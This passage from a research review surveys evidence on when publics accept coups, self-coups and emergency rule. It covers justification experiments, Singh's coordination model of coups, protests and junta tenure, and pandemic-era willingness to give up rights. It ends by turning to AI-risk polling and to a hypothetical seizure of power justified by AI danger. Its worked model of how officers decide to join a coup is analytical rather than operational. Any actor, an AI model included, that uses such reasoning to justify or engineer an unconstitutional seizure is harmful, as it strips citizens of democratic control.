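The two main experiments used different scales, so their results can only be compared roughly. In Lupu and colleagues' experiment, learning that the other side had redrawn districts first raised "justified" ratings by 0.37 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close to the effect of party in Bor and Mazepus's American experiment and far above the 0.01 they found for a warning about rivals. But it was the largest effect Lupu and colleagues found, and calling an act justified is not quite the same as supporting it.

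An earlier violation is a specific event, and anyone who believes it happened has a grievance. Any politician can say "We are protecting democracy" at any time, and the claim gives people nothing to check. How the experiments presented the two reasons also matters. Lupu and colleagues mostly stated the earlier violation as a fact. In Bor and Mazepus's article, a party accused its rivals, and critics replied.

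That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the story about ignored court rulings the governor made the accusation himself. He said the rulings were illegitimate because the other party had packed the courts, and the share of people who thought him justified still rose by eight points. But no one in the story contradicted him. The president in Albertus and Grossman's study also accused his opponents of having tilted the court, and he did no better than when he cited his mandate.

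Every version of Albertus and Grossman's story gave a reason, so all three reasons may have raised support by the same amount. But if appeals to a majority do almost nothing, as Bor and Mazepus found, an effective accusation should have raised support more than the other two reasons did. The accusation may have failed because the offence, loosening a nomination process, sounds less serious than packing a court.

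Citing a specific earlier offence probably persuades some people if they believe it happened, while a bare claim to be saving democracy probably persuades hardly anyone who was not already on the speaker's side. It is hard to get people to believe the accusation. Myanmar's army accused its opponents of stealing an election, which would have been a serious violation, but few voters seem to have believed it.

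### Experiments on military takeovers

Redrawing districts and changing the rules for a broadcasting council are much milder acts than a coup, and people are probably harder to persuade when the act is worse. When Lupu and colleagues replaced "at the margin of the law" with "outside the law" in later online surveys, fewer people agreed.

Fewer experiments have tested takeovers themselves, and the clearest one varied the name of the act, not the reason for it. In *What's in a name?*, Grewal and Kinney (2022) asked people in Egypt, Algeria and Tunisia about the military hypothetically removing the president. Support was 15 to 50 points lower when the question called this a coup. Even the smallest drop was larger than any effect Lupu and colleagues found for an earlier violation. Grewal and Kinney conclude that people's objection to coups may be superficial because it depends so much on the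 word.

This would explain why officers insist they have carried out a revolution or a rescue. It also fits the Zechmeister experiment, in which Americans barely reacted when a question about coups spelled out what a coup involves. In a real takeover, however, no neutral interviewer decides what to call it, and people choose the label partly based on which side they are on, as Egyptians did in 2013.

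Two other experiments varied the circumstances but gave no justification. *Do pandemics reduce support for democracy?* describes a survey of 756 people in Myanmar in June 2022, 16 months after the coup. Participants rated imagined versions of Myanmar in 2023, which differed in whether elected government had returned and whether the Covid situation was good or bad. They preferred elected government by a wide margin in either case, but the margin was smaller when the pandemic was severe. *I'm from the Government, and I'm Here to Help* describes an experiment in the United States by Blankshain, Cohn and Lupton, who varied several features of an imagined domestic use of force. People were less willing to support it against protests than after a natural disaster or a terrorist attack, and they generally preferred the police or the National Guard to the regular military.

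Both experiments presented the danger to participants as a fact, whereas a coup leader has to convince people that it exists. None of these studies described the same military takeover to everyone while varying only what the officers said about it, so they did not test whether a promise to hand power back wins support.

### One article against years of propaganda

A paragraph in a survey is much less persuasive than a government can be. Rulers repeat their case for months, on channels they may own, and a real emergency frightens people in a way a questionnaire can't. Albertus and Grossman concede that people could be easier to manipulate where biased media have given them one-sided messages for years.

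Evidence from South Korea partly supports this objection. About 68% of people who watched at least an hour a day of political videos by conservative YouTubers said Yoon's martial law was justified, according to SCMP's *In South Korea, right-wing YouTube viewers more likely to support Yoon Suk-yeol*. But many of these viewers presumably already liked Yoon when they chose those channels.

Propaganda may also work without making any particular reason convincing. Park and Sato found that people more hostile to the opposition were more likely to support martial law, and that this hostility weakened the link between how they judged the economy and whether they held the president to account. Kang and Kim found that South Koreans who felt strong hostility towards the other camp in the impeachment dispute were more willing to justify undemocratic methods, and that commitment to the rule of law was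 the best protection against this. Years of attacks on opponents could build up so much hostility that people would accept almost any reason for a seizure of power. An experiment that changes one sentence in an article would not measure the effect of those years of attacks.

Bor and Mazepus reply that surveys are likely to exaggerate the power of a message, because survey participants are a captive audience. Their American participants knew that questions about the article would follow, and four in ten still couldn't pick out the stated reason. Outside a survey, people busy with jobs and children pay less attention to a spokesperson on the evening news.

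This is a good reply for a single statement about a dull law. It is weaker for a coup, since most people will listen closely when a colonel announces on the radio that he has taken power. The Polish experiment, which made participants pay attention, is the better guide to that moment. In that experiment, the warning about rivals moved a party's own supporters by 0.08 and its opponents not at all. The reply also doesn't account for repetition. Someone who forgets one article may still absorb a slogan that state television broadcasts every night for a year, especially if it accuses particular people of particular crimes.

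## Does public backing change whether a seizure succeeds or ends?

Public backing probably helps soldiers take power, mainly because a visible crowd convinces other soldiers that the takeover will work. Supporters have much less control over when the soldiers leave. The evidence on both points is indirect, since nobody can observe the same coup with and without public backing.

### Why officers watch the street

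A few hundred soldiers can capture a president, but they cannot hold a country if the rest of the army turns on them. Every other commander has to pick a side within hours, and the wrong choice can mean prison or death. Naunihal Singh studies that choice in *Seizing Power*, using interviews with officers and a database of known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers told him that they wanted to be on the side more likely to win and that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported.

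Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what he expects the others to do. He rejects the idea that it is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

Suppose a general has arrested the president, and his coup will succeed if at least six of ten battalion commanders near the capital join him. An eleventh commander, a colonel whose battalion is too small to affect the result, has to decide what to do. The numbers measure how good or bad each outcome would be for the colonel.

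| The colonel's choice | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | 4 (promotion) | −10 (court martial) |
| Stays loyal | −4 (dismissal) | 2 (a grateful president) |

If the coup's chance of success is p, joining is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) on average, and staying loyal is worth −4p + 2(1 − p). Joining is better when p is above 0.6.

In the morning, the colonel thinks each of the ten other commanders has a 50% chance of joining. If they decide independently, there is a 38% chance that at least six will join, so he stays loyal. By noon a huge crowd is cheering the general's soldiers, and he raises his estimate for each commander to 60%. The chance that at least six will join rises to 63%, so he joins too. The payoffs haven't changed, and he may still like the president. If the other commanders reason as he does, and expect each other to, nearly all of them will join. A crowd defending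 the president could have the opposite effect.

Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh draws on research into common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A crowd in the main square is common knowledge even if it is a poor sample of the country. A secret poll showing that 70% of the country wanted the president gone would affect a coup much less, because no commander would know whether the others had read it.

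In Singh's account, plotters can create the same impression without any supporters by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which he calls "making a fact". According to Australian Outlook, Singh found a strong link between the plotters' rank and their success. A general's claim to have the army behind him is easier to believe than a captain's, but a general also commands more troops, so the link fits the battle theory too.

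Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, also models coups as a coordination problem among elites, but gives crowds no independent effect. In the model, success depends on arms, command and proximity, so a larger mob doesn't improve the odds. Capozza also argues that plotters strike as soon as the odds justify the risk of hanging, which keeps the success rate near one-half. If so, public sympathy might lead to more coup attempts without raising the share that succeed.

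### Protests as a signal

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models protest as a public signal that helps elites coordinate. In the model, elites "overreact" to protest. An officer gives it more weight than it deserves as evidence of national opinion because he knows the other officers have seen it too. The model implies that protests should matter more where the media are free to report them, and the paper's data on protests and coups support this.

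A free press can also help a ruler survive. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, 2019) presents a model in which a ruler normally stays in office if citizens do nothing, but after a coup he is out unless they act to bring him back. He can therefore gain from having informed citizens. President Erdoğan's video call to a Turkish news channel during the 2016 coup attempt is a good example.

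*Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (Johnson and Thyne, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on how the location and type of protest affect coups, covering attempts worldwide from 1951 to 2005. Johnson and Thyne expected protests to encourage plotters by showing that a government lacks legitimacy, helping plotters coordinate and making foreign governments less likely to punish them. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, the study used data on 403 attempts in 150 countries and found that protests near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250%, while protests elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protests raised it by nearly 75% and violent ones by 13%.

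The digest's conclusion that nonviolence is nearly six times more effective compares only the two increases. By the same figures, a coup is about one and a half times as likely with nonviolent protests as with violent ones (1.75 divided by 1.13). Coups also remain rare in both cases. The 403 attempts work out at roughly one per country every 20 years, or a 0.4% chance a month, which a 250% increase would raise to about 1.4%.

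These figures show whether soldiers try to seize power, not whether they succeed. The protesters were also opposing a government, and many may not have wanted the army to replace it.

### Does support for democracy deter plotters?

If a hostile public makes officers hesitate, solid public support for democracy should protect it. In 2013, the political scientists Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán raised a similar possibility about Latin America, that elites judge from public opinion whether a coup would be welcome, but they did not test it.

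Cassell, Booth and Seligson (2018), in *Support for Coups in the Americas*, studied support for coups in 21 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2004 and 2014. Democratic attitudes had a meaningful effect on that support. National wealth had a weak one, although modernisation theory holds that countries become more democratic as they grow richer. They infer that changes in the values of both ordinary people and elites have done more than modernisation to consolidate democracy.

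The study explains what people say about coups but does not test whether their opinions prevent any. People who value democracy can be expected to dislike coups, but the study does not show whether officers notice this and hold back. Responses to the AmericasBarometer question about crime offer little support for this. In 2008, Guyanese were more willing than Hondurans to justify a coup over crime, but Honduras was the one that had a coup the following year. In Myanmar, the army staged a coup against a party that had just won a landslide.

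Any effect of public opinion on coups is also hard to isolate because causation may run the other way. People may reject coups because their country has stopped having them, and a generation that has seen only elections may come to think of soldiers in government as absurd.

### The civilians who invite the army

Most people who are fed up with a president never contact an officer, but parties, protest movements and business figures turn their discontent into something soldiers can see and use. In the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature*, the political scientist Salah Ben Hammou finds some kind of civilian support in 189 of 242 successful coups since 1950, or 78%, and in virtually all of those from the past two decades. In most of the exceptions, one officer ousted another from a junta.

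Ben Hammou distinguishes civilians who help start a coup from those who help it last. The first group may organise protests calling for the army to act, as disgruntled members of Sudan's transitional government did in Khartoum in late 2021, days before the army removed the prime minister. Others in this group work in secret. Political parties built cells inside the armed forces before the coups in Bolivia in 1952, Iraq in 1963 and Afghanistan in 1978. In Benin, the authorities detained a businessman and a former sports minister in September 2024 over an alleged plot to bribe members of the security services.

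The second group appears once the coup is under way. In Niger, a coalition of civil society groups called M62 brought out larger crowds for the junta than had earlier protested for President Bazoum. Thousands of people joined a pro-junta militia when neighbouring states threatened to intervene. Other civilians take jobs in the new government, and a junta that steps aside can keep its influence by leaving these allies in power.

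The 78% figure is based on a low threshold for civilian support, since a secret party cell counts just as a crowd of thousands does. It also leaves out failed coups, as Ben Hammou acknowledges, so it does not show that civilian allies make a coup more likely to succeed. If 78% of failed coups also had civilian allies, having them would seem to make no difference.

Much of this support may also be a result of success. A coup that fails within hours has no chance to hold a victory rally or hand out ministries. Plotters can produce crowds too, as the security services' help for Tamarod in Egypt suggests. When Zimbabwe's army tried to make Robert Mugabe resign in 2017 and he refused, it encouraged people to demonstrate against him and permitted protests that the authorities would not have accepted before. Protests and coups can also share a cause, such as a stolen election or a collapsing economy,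 so they might occur together even if neither affected the other.

Pictures of cheering crowds may also influence officers abroad. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* argues that these scenes in Niger and Gabon signalled that a takeover can win public support. Civilians in neighbouring countries may react differently, since support for democracy rose among Malians and Liberians just after Guinea's 2008 coup.

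### Do crowds push soldiers towards democracy?

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, studied how political institutions changed after coups worldwide between 1950 and 2019. They measured democracy on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They counted the public as mobilised if a nonviolent campaign of more than 1,000 people was demanding regime change or had recently done so, and they assumed that a campaign's effect halved every two years. They used exact dates so that a reform would not count as the result of a later protest.

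Adding up their estimates gives the predicted change in a country's score in the year of a coup, a campaign or both.

| Event | Non-democracies only | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup, no campaign | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Campaign, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Successful coup with a campaign | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Failed coup with a campaign | +2.3 | +2.2 |

In non-democracies, a successful coup led towards democracy if a popular campaign was under way and towards autocracy if not. Dahl and Gleditsch argue that a coup exposes splits in the regime, which gives its leaders more reason to make concessions to a crowd. In Portugal in 1974, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship had not set out to create a democracy. Huge crowds celebrated, and demonstrations the next year strengthened the moderates within the army.

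The results for all countries are more relevant to soldiers who remove an elected government, and they are much less hopeful. When the sample includes democracies, the predicted gain after a successful coup with a campaign falls from 1.7 points to 0.1. The predicted gain after a campaign without a coup is far larger. Part of the fall occurs because a country that already scores 10, the top of the scale, can only go down. The estimate is also imprecise, and Dahl and Gleditsch interpret it more favourably, as a sign that mobilisation can offset the damage a coup does.

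The study is less informative about people who applaud a coup and later want the soldiers to go. The campaigns it covers demanded a new regime, and most were already under way or recent when the coup took place. Only three campaigns began after a coup in the same calendar year where there had been none before. The findings stayed similar when Dahl and Gleditsch left out campaigns that began before the coup, but starting a movement under a junta seems to be rare.

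Even a strong movement may win only a temporary concession. After Sudan's army deposed its ruler in April 2019, continued protests forced the generals to share power with civilians, as Neu (2021) recounts. A coup in 2021 ended that arrangement.

### From 22 days to several years

Soldiers used to give up formal power quickly. Yekple and Mitkov cite a finding by Jonathan Powell and Ben Hammou that, between 2002 and 2020, coup leaders in Africa held power for a median of 22 days before transferring it. Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, explains that a handover to any civilian counts as a transfer, even if the civilian is a figurehead. The officers may have kept their influence or planned to run for president later. The figure therefore measures the time to a formal handover, which could still be years before an election.

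Real withdrawals were common too, though far from certain. Powell and a colleague found that as many as half of coups between 1990 and 2017 were followed by democracy within three years. Sebastian Elischer, quoted in ADF's *Coups Rarely End With Smooth Road Back to Civilian Rule* (2023), found that juntas restored civilian government after about half of 32 coups between 1989 and 2017. But he says democracies do not emerge even then, and that rival officers often attempted counter-coups during the transition. He and Powell could both be partly right if many of the new democracies were short-lived. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research showing that half of democratic transitions after coups fail within ten years.

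By November 2024, Powell could not find any African junta since 2021 that had left power even nominally. Two coup leaders have won presidential elections without first giving up power. Mahamat Déby of Chad won more than 60% of the vote in May 2024, and Brice Oligui Nguema of Gabon won over 90% in April 2025, according to Index on Censorship.

The juntas of Burkina Faso, Niger and Madagascar all announced time limits, so Yekple and Mitkov go too far when they write that officers no longer bother to promise a return to elected government. Guinea-Bissau's junta, which took power in November 2025, also promised a one-year transition. On the first anniversary of the coup, it postponed the presidential and legislative elections until November 2028 (ABC News, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026). The transitional president, General Horta Inta-a, blamed a lack of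 "technical, material and financial conditions" (allAfrica, *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years*, 2026).

Public backing may even help a junta stay longer. *Understanding Africa's Coups*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues that coup leaders use popular support, real or not, to negotiate longer transitions. It puts the average transition in the Sahel at three years, compared with the twelve months that West African states negotiated with Niger's junta in 2010. The argument is plausible because outside governments find it awkward to demand elections that the public does not seem to be asking for. But nobody has compared popular and unpopular juntas to see which stay longer, and a junta that stays longer also has more time to manufacture the appearance of support.

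### Why supporters cannot enforce the end

Most Africans who would accept a takeover want civilian rule afterwards, but they face the same problem as the colonel, with worse possible outcomes. Each person would protest against a missed deadline only if they expected enough others to join, and the junta can make that hard to judge. Mali has banned opposition protests, and Burkina Faso's junta has abducted and detained critics. When people are afraid to answer pollsters honestly, those who want elections may not know they are the majority.

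After the coup, the crowd also loses the military allies that made it powerful. It could once turn commanders against the president, but many of those commanders now have ministries or larger budgets to protect. Yekple and Mitkov argue that citizens support a coup to punish one leader, while the army has permanent reasons to stay, including protection from prosecution. According to Elischer, junta leaders are unlikely to return to the barracks if they think handing over power is riskier for them than keeping it.

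The groups that organised the original crowds may not be able to gather them again. Some of their leaders will have accepted government posts, and some groups fall out with the soldiers, as Mali's M5-RFP protest movement did after welcoming the 2020 coup. The soldiers also tend to give a respectable excuse for delaying elections, such as an incomplete voter roll or a lack of money, and few people will risk prison over what looks like an administrative problem.

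Other soldiers are often the more immediate threat to a junta. Young soldiers led the August 2026 mutiny in Niger, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026), and Russian forces intervened. But soldiers who remove a disappointing junta do not always restore elections, and Captain Traoré did not after his coup in Burkina Faso.

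## Do people accept emergency rule against a danger they have not yet felt?

Many people accept emergency rule for a while if the danger looks close and a lawful government is in charge. Early in the Covid pandemic, most people surveyed in 15 countries said they would give up rights to contain a virus that few of them had caught. Their willingness fell as the danger receded. The evidence on more distant dangers, such as climate change, is weaker, and none of it comes from asking people to accept an unconstitutional seizure of power.

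The self-coups in Peru and Tunisia and the coups in the Sahel took place during crises that people were already living through. A seizure meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would instead be justified by a warning. The closest evidence comes from research on a new disease, climate change, and wars and attacks that had not happened.

### Spain during the pandemic

Amat, Arenas and colleagues surveyed Spaniards online eight times between January 2020 and January 2024 for *Pandemics meet democracy* (2025). The first survey was before the outbreak reached Europe, and the second was in March 2020, just after the government ordered people to stay at home. Between 773 and 2,198 people answered each time. Many took part more than once, so the researchers could track how individuals changed.

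From March 2020, each survey included an experiment in which randomly chosen groups read the same two statements, each group about one threat: the coronavirus, climate change or international terrorism. One was that drastic measures must be taken to stop the threat, even if they limited individual freedom, and the other was that people needed to unite around a strong leader to tackle it. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 0 to 10, calculated from the estimates in Amat and colleagues' supporting information.

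| | March 2020 | June 2020 | September 2021 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit freedom to stop Covid | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Limit freedom to stop climate change | 6.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Limit freedom to stop terrorism | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Strong leader against Covid | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Strong leader against climate change | 7.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Strong leader against terrorism | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

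In March 2020, Covid was a much more persuasive reason for limiting freedom than climate change or terrorism. It later became less persuasive, and about half of that decline came within three months, by which time the government had relaxed the strict lockdown. By January 2024, Covid was slightly less persuasive than the other two.

Amat and colleagues conclude that Spaniards were adjusting to circumstances, not changing their minds about the value of liberty. The timing fits, but some people may also have turned against restrictions because they had lived under them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also has no figures from before the outbreak, so we cannot tell how far agreement had risen by March 2020. Fear of the virus seems to have affected answers about other dangers too. Agreement with drastic measures against climate change fell by 1.3 points between March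 and June, although the threat from climate change had not lessened.

Support for a strong leader fell less, perhaps because people can agree with that statement and still want a prime minister who answers to parliament. Still, Amat and colleagues point out in *Els dilemes democràtics de la COVID-19* that the coordination an epidemic requires can concentrate power in the national executive and weaken the separation of powers.

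Support for more expert government lasted longer. Amat and colleagues combined three questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether expertise should count for more than ideology. The average rose from 4.78 in January 2020 to 5.09 in March and was still 4.99 four years later. More than half of the initial rise remained on the most direct question, whether experts should decide policy instead of politicians. But the average had almost returned to its starting point on whether politicians should put their programmes aside and treat problems as technical.

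The share of respondents who put honesty first in a good politician fell from 55% to 45% at the start of the pandemic, while the share who put competence first rose from about 15% to 22%. Both changes had partly reversed by 2024. Amat and colleagues do not think Spaniards had become less democratic, and a voter can want better-qualified ministers without wanting to abolish elections. But someone who seized power and appointed respected scientists would offer something many people already wanted.

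### Giving up rights in 15 countries

In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023) analysed about 550,000 online survey responses. Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, and 13,352 came from a longer questionnaire in seven countries in spring 2020. The poorest people were underrepresented, but reweighting the answers made little difference to the main results.

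At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77% said they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms during such a crisis to protect the health of society. The figure ranged from 42% in Japan to 83% in China. A more revealing question asked whether people would "suspend democratic procedures" and give their president or prime minister more power so that the government could act quickly. Over the ten months of the weekly survey, 57% were willing. In the longer questionnaire, 45% were, among people who had not first read a warning about the virus. (Neither figure includes China, where the researchers did not ask the question.)

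These figures are well above the 30% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean who told the AmericasBarometer in 2021 that a president could be justified in closing the legislature in very difficult times. However, the countries and the question wording differ. "Democratic procedures" could mean a parliamentary debate or a local election, and many people who would postpone one of those would presumably object to soldiers locking the parliament building.

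Some other answers suggest that people had not thought hard about what each measure involved. Alsan and colleagues asked respondents how many of every 100 expected deaths a policy would have to prevent for them to support it. The average was 43 for a recommendation to stay at home and 52 for arresting people who went out without permission, a much smaller gap than one would expect.

To test whether fear made people more willing to give up rights, Alsan and colleagues ran an experiment in six of the seven countries, all but China. Half the participants read about how an epidemic grows exponentially, how it can overwhelm hospitals and how public health measures slow it. This raised their worry by 0.13 standard deviations. From that small change, the researchers estimated the effect of a full standard deviation's rise in worry, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The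 share willing to suspend democratic procedures would rise by about 14 percentage points, though chance could just about explain that result. Approval of a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections would rise by 0.66 points on a four-point scale, a clearer effect.

The warning itself had an effect of only about two points, which is the 14-point estimate multiplied by 0.13. The 14-point estimate depends on the assumption that the text worked only through fear. But participants also read why restrictions would help, which could have persuaded them without frightening them.

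Real deaths had a similar effect. Alsan and colleagues compared weeks with more and fewer Covid deaths in the same region and found that one standard deviation more deaths raised willingness to suspend democratic procedures by about two points. Fear seems to be powerful, but neither a well-designed explanation nor a week with more local deaths added much to it. However, participants were already living through a pandemic, and a first warning about an unfamiliar danger might have a larger effect, or none.

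Willingness to give up rights declined in the other countries too, by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and the middle of June 2020. The link between worry and willingness stayed roughly the same throughout, which suggests that people became less willing mainly because they were less afraid. Alsan and colleagues conclude that governments need safeguards to ensure that restrictions end when the crisis does.

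Learning what emergency powers can lead to makes people more cautious. For *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, Alsan and colleagues surveyed 8,206 people in five Western democracies and told some of them how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain Covid. Those people became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them for good, but no more supportive of democratic procedures in general.

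Personal experience may have a similar effect. South Koreans who had migrated from the North during the Korean War, or had close relatives who did, were much less willing than other South Koreans to give up rights during the pandemic. This is better evidence that memory can make people protective of their freedom than the surveys on Yoon's martial law, in which older people were more tolerant of it than the young.

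### Climate change

Most of the harm from climate change is still to come, and people depend on scientists to tell them how bad it will be. Some writers admire authoritarian governments because they can act on the environment without elections or constitutional limits in the way, though whether such governments do better is an open question.

Concern about the climate does not reliably predict whether someone would accept less democratic rule. In a German survey, one in four respondents said they were generally willing to use undemocratic means to achieve their climate policy goals. The share was about as high among opponents of further climate action as among supporters. Someone who thinks climate policy will ruin the country also sees a danger, and may be just as tempted to ignore a court or silence the other side.

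People who trust science may accept authoritarian ideas in a crisis that they would otherwise reject. In an experiment with 1,480 Germans and 1,511 Spaniards, participants read statements about obeying authority and punishing those who disobey, either in general terms or applied to a crisis. The crisis wording raised agreement most among people who trusted science and did not otherwise have authoritarian views. These people would probably reject a general question about strongman rule, so a survey of regime preference would miss them.

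In another experiment, reading about the threat of climate change made most people angrier and more willing to act against it. People with authoritarian leanings became less angry and less willing to act, but their authoritarian attitudes grew stronger. The researchers suggest that these people redirected their anger from the leaders who had failed to deal with the problem to people who did not conform. Warnings about climate change could therefore increase support for harsh government among people who do not want the government to act on it.

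Support also depends on who would take the decisions. In an experiment in two countries, reminding people of the climate threat increased support for leaving decisions to the executive, but not for leaving them to experts. Support for rule by experts was high with or without the reminder, even among people who opposed stricter climate policies. Participants recognised that it was less democratic but still considered it fairer and more acceptable.

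Amat and colleagues' figures suggest that climate change has not produced anything like the mood of March 2020. In January 2024, Spaniards' agreement with limiting freedom to stop climate change was close to the midpoint of the scale. But it was no lower than their agreement with limiting freedom to stop terrorism, which had already killed many people in Spain, so people can take a danger seriously before they have felt it.

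### Threats of war and terrorism

Researchers found that a threat of war can make people more forgiving of a politician who breaks democratic rules. In their preregistered experiment in December 2023, 2,611 Americans read about a fictional presidential candidate from their own party. In one version, he issued executive orders to get around Congress and restricted critical media. In the other, he was willing to work with Congress and respected the media.

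Participants later read either that a conflict with Russia over Ukraine or with China over Taiwan was escalating, or that there was peace. They then rated how well Johnson would handle the situation and how likely they were to vote for him. In peacetime, the undemocratic Johnson was far less popular than the democratic one. The threat of war significantly narrowed the gap, but participants as a whole still preferred the democratic Johnson.

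Republicans reacted most strongly to the threat of war and no longer preferred the democratic Johnson at all. Independents considered both versions of Johnson equally capable but still preferred to vote for the democratic one. Democrats changed least. In peacetime the three groups had not differed significantly, so the Republicans' reaction was not due to a greater tolerance of undemocratic behaviour to begin with.

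The researchers think people see rule-breaking as a sign of toughness, which they value more when they expect a fight. In two earlier experiments, Americans considered undemocratic candidates more aggressive and intimidating than democratic ones, but less competent and less friendly. In the main experiment, people who remembered Johnson as tough were less likely to vote for him in peacetime and more likely to do so when war threatened. This result is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how tough he seemed independently of how he behaved.

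The experiment did not test whether people accept a threat of war as an excuse. Johnson had broken the rules before the danger arose and never gave it as his reason. He also would still have had to win an election. The result is better evidence of the kind of leader people want in a dangerous time than of how they would judge a president who cited the danger and closed Congress.

Blankshain and colleagues asked Americans about a more limited use of power. In the summer of 2020, each of 1,241 people read three invented cases of a government responding to an event inside the United States. The event was a hurricane, a terrorist threat, a disease outbreak, a Black Lives Matter protest or a protest against pandemic restrictions. The terrorist threat involved several car bombs that had not yet gone off. The cases also varied in who responded, whether the responders were armed, and whether they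 came to deliver supplies or maintain order.

Americans accepted force more readily after disasters and against terrorists than against protesters, but even then they did not support soldiers unconditionally. Their approval evidently depended on whether they thought guns would help. On a seven-point scale, arming the responders raised approval by 0.39 points when the danger was car bombs, but lowered it by 0.62 points after a hurricane and by 0.58 points in a disease outbreak.

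The general preference for the police or the National Guard (a part-time force that normally answers to state governors) over the army also depended on the event. Sending the military instead of the police to a Black Lives Matter protest lowered approval by 0.89 points, or almost a quarter. But in a disease outbreak, sending active-duty troops instead of the police raised approval by 0.42 points. Sending any force to maintain order in an outbreak, rather than to distribute supplies, lowered approval by 0.63 points.

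This survey took place during a real pandemic, yet people approved less of interventions in a disease outbreak than after a hurricane. Living through a danger did not make them keen on a forceful response to it. But Americans were by then bitterly divided over pandemic restrictions, so they may have been reacting to that dispute as much as to the disease.

### When a warning works

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars in Copenhagen developed securitisation theory in the 1990s to describe how a problem comes to be treated as a political emergency. In this theory, a leader first declares that a danger threatens the survival of the nation or something else people value. The leader then claims that ordinary rules are too slow or too weak to deal with it, and demands extraordinary measures. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim.

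Under this theory, a danger becomes an emergency only if people accept that it is one, whether or not the danger is real. President Yoon made the full argument when he declared martial law in South Korea, but most people did not accept that "anti-state forces" were about to destroy the country. In March 2020, Spain's government made a similar argument about Covid-19, and the public accepted it almost at once.

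The theory does not predict well which claims people will accept, and it is vague about who the audience is. Yoon needed his soldiers and legislators to believe him that night more than he needed the public to. An officer who doubts the emergency may still go along if he expects other officers to. The reasoning can also become circular if the only evidence that people accepted a threat is that the leader got away with the measures. Surveys help because they measure acceptance separately from the outcome.

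Four features may help to explain why acceptance differed between the cases.

| Danger | Could people see the harm? | Were there trusted experts? | Did the measures have an end date? | Was the power lawful? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid in spring 2020 | Yes, in hospitals and death counts | Yes, doctors and epidemiologists | Often, but governments could renew them | Mostly | Strong support that soon declined |
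| Climate change | Partly | Yes, though not for everyone | Not mentioned | Varied | Moderate support for drastic measures |
| War with Russia or China | Not at home | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The candidate evaded legal limits | Smaller penalty for undemocratic behaviour |
| Car bombs | Not yet | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Presented as an official response | Armed response preferred |

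Visible harm probably matters a good deal, since support for restrictions followed the course of the pandemic. But people also reacted to hypothetical wars and bombs in questionnaires, so it is not essential. Those dangers are familiar, however. An unfamiliar future danger is harder to picture, and people would have to rely more on those who claim to understand it.

Trusted experts may partly make up for this. The German and Spanish experiment suggests so, as does the lasting preference for expertise in Spain. However, none of these researchers varied what the experts said, or tested what happens when experts disagree or when people suspect that the experts work for whoever wants the power.

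There is even less evidence about end dates. Support for restricting freedom faded without one, but that does not show that promising one would have made people more willing to accept restrictions at the start. A deadline might reassure them, or it might make the danger seem less serious. This gap in the evidence is serious for custodial seizures because their leaders all say they will leave.

### Accepting a lockdown is not accepting a coup

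Accepting lawful emergency measures is a much weaker commitment than accepting a seizure of power. Spain's constitution let the government declare a state of alarm for 15 days, but extending it required parliament's approval. In 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled the strict lockdown unconstitutional. Voters could also remove the government at the next election. A Spaniard who agreed to stay at home in March 2020 accepted severe limits on daily life but kept some means of ending them.

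People who accept a custodial seizure have to trust whoever took power to give it back. That trust matters more because public support for emergency measures can fall quickly, as support for pandemic restrictions did in 2020. A lawful government that loses support can expect opposition in parliament and at the polls, but a junta can ignore the loss, as the officers in the Sahel who missed their deadlines for handing back power have done.

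The two kinds of acceptance also seem to come from different people. In the pandemic survey, the poorest quarter were 14 percentage points less willing than the richest quarter to give up rights, and Black Americans were eight points less willing than white Americans. In Latin America in 2021, the poorest fifth were more likely than the richest fifth to say that corruption would justify a coup. The surveys covered different countries, so the comparison is rough, but a poor person who distrusts the authorities could easily resent a lockdown and still welcome a takeover.

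The 57% who would suspend democratic procedures in a pandemic are a poor guide to how many people would accept a seizure of power against some other danger. Many of them would probably refuse if the person asking for more power had no legal right to it. But support could also exceed 57%, since some people who hated pandemic restrictions might support a seizure by a leader from their own side.

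## What do people think about AI danger and who should control AI?

Nearly three-quarters of Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but voters rank the cost of living as a much more important issue. Large majorities want safety rules and slower development, but people disagree about who should control AI. Most of the polling is American, and none of the polls below included a question about an unconstitutional seizure of power.

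### Fear of catastrophe

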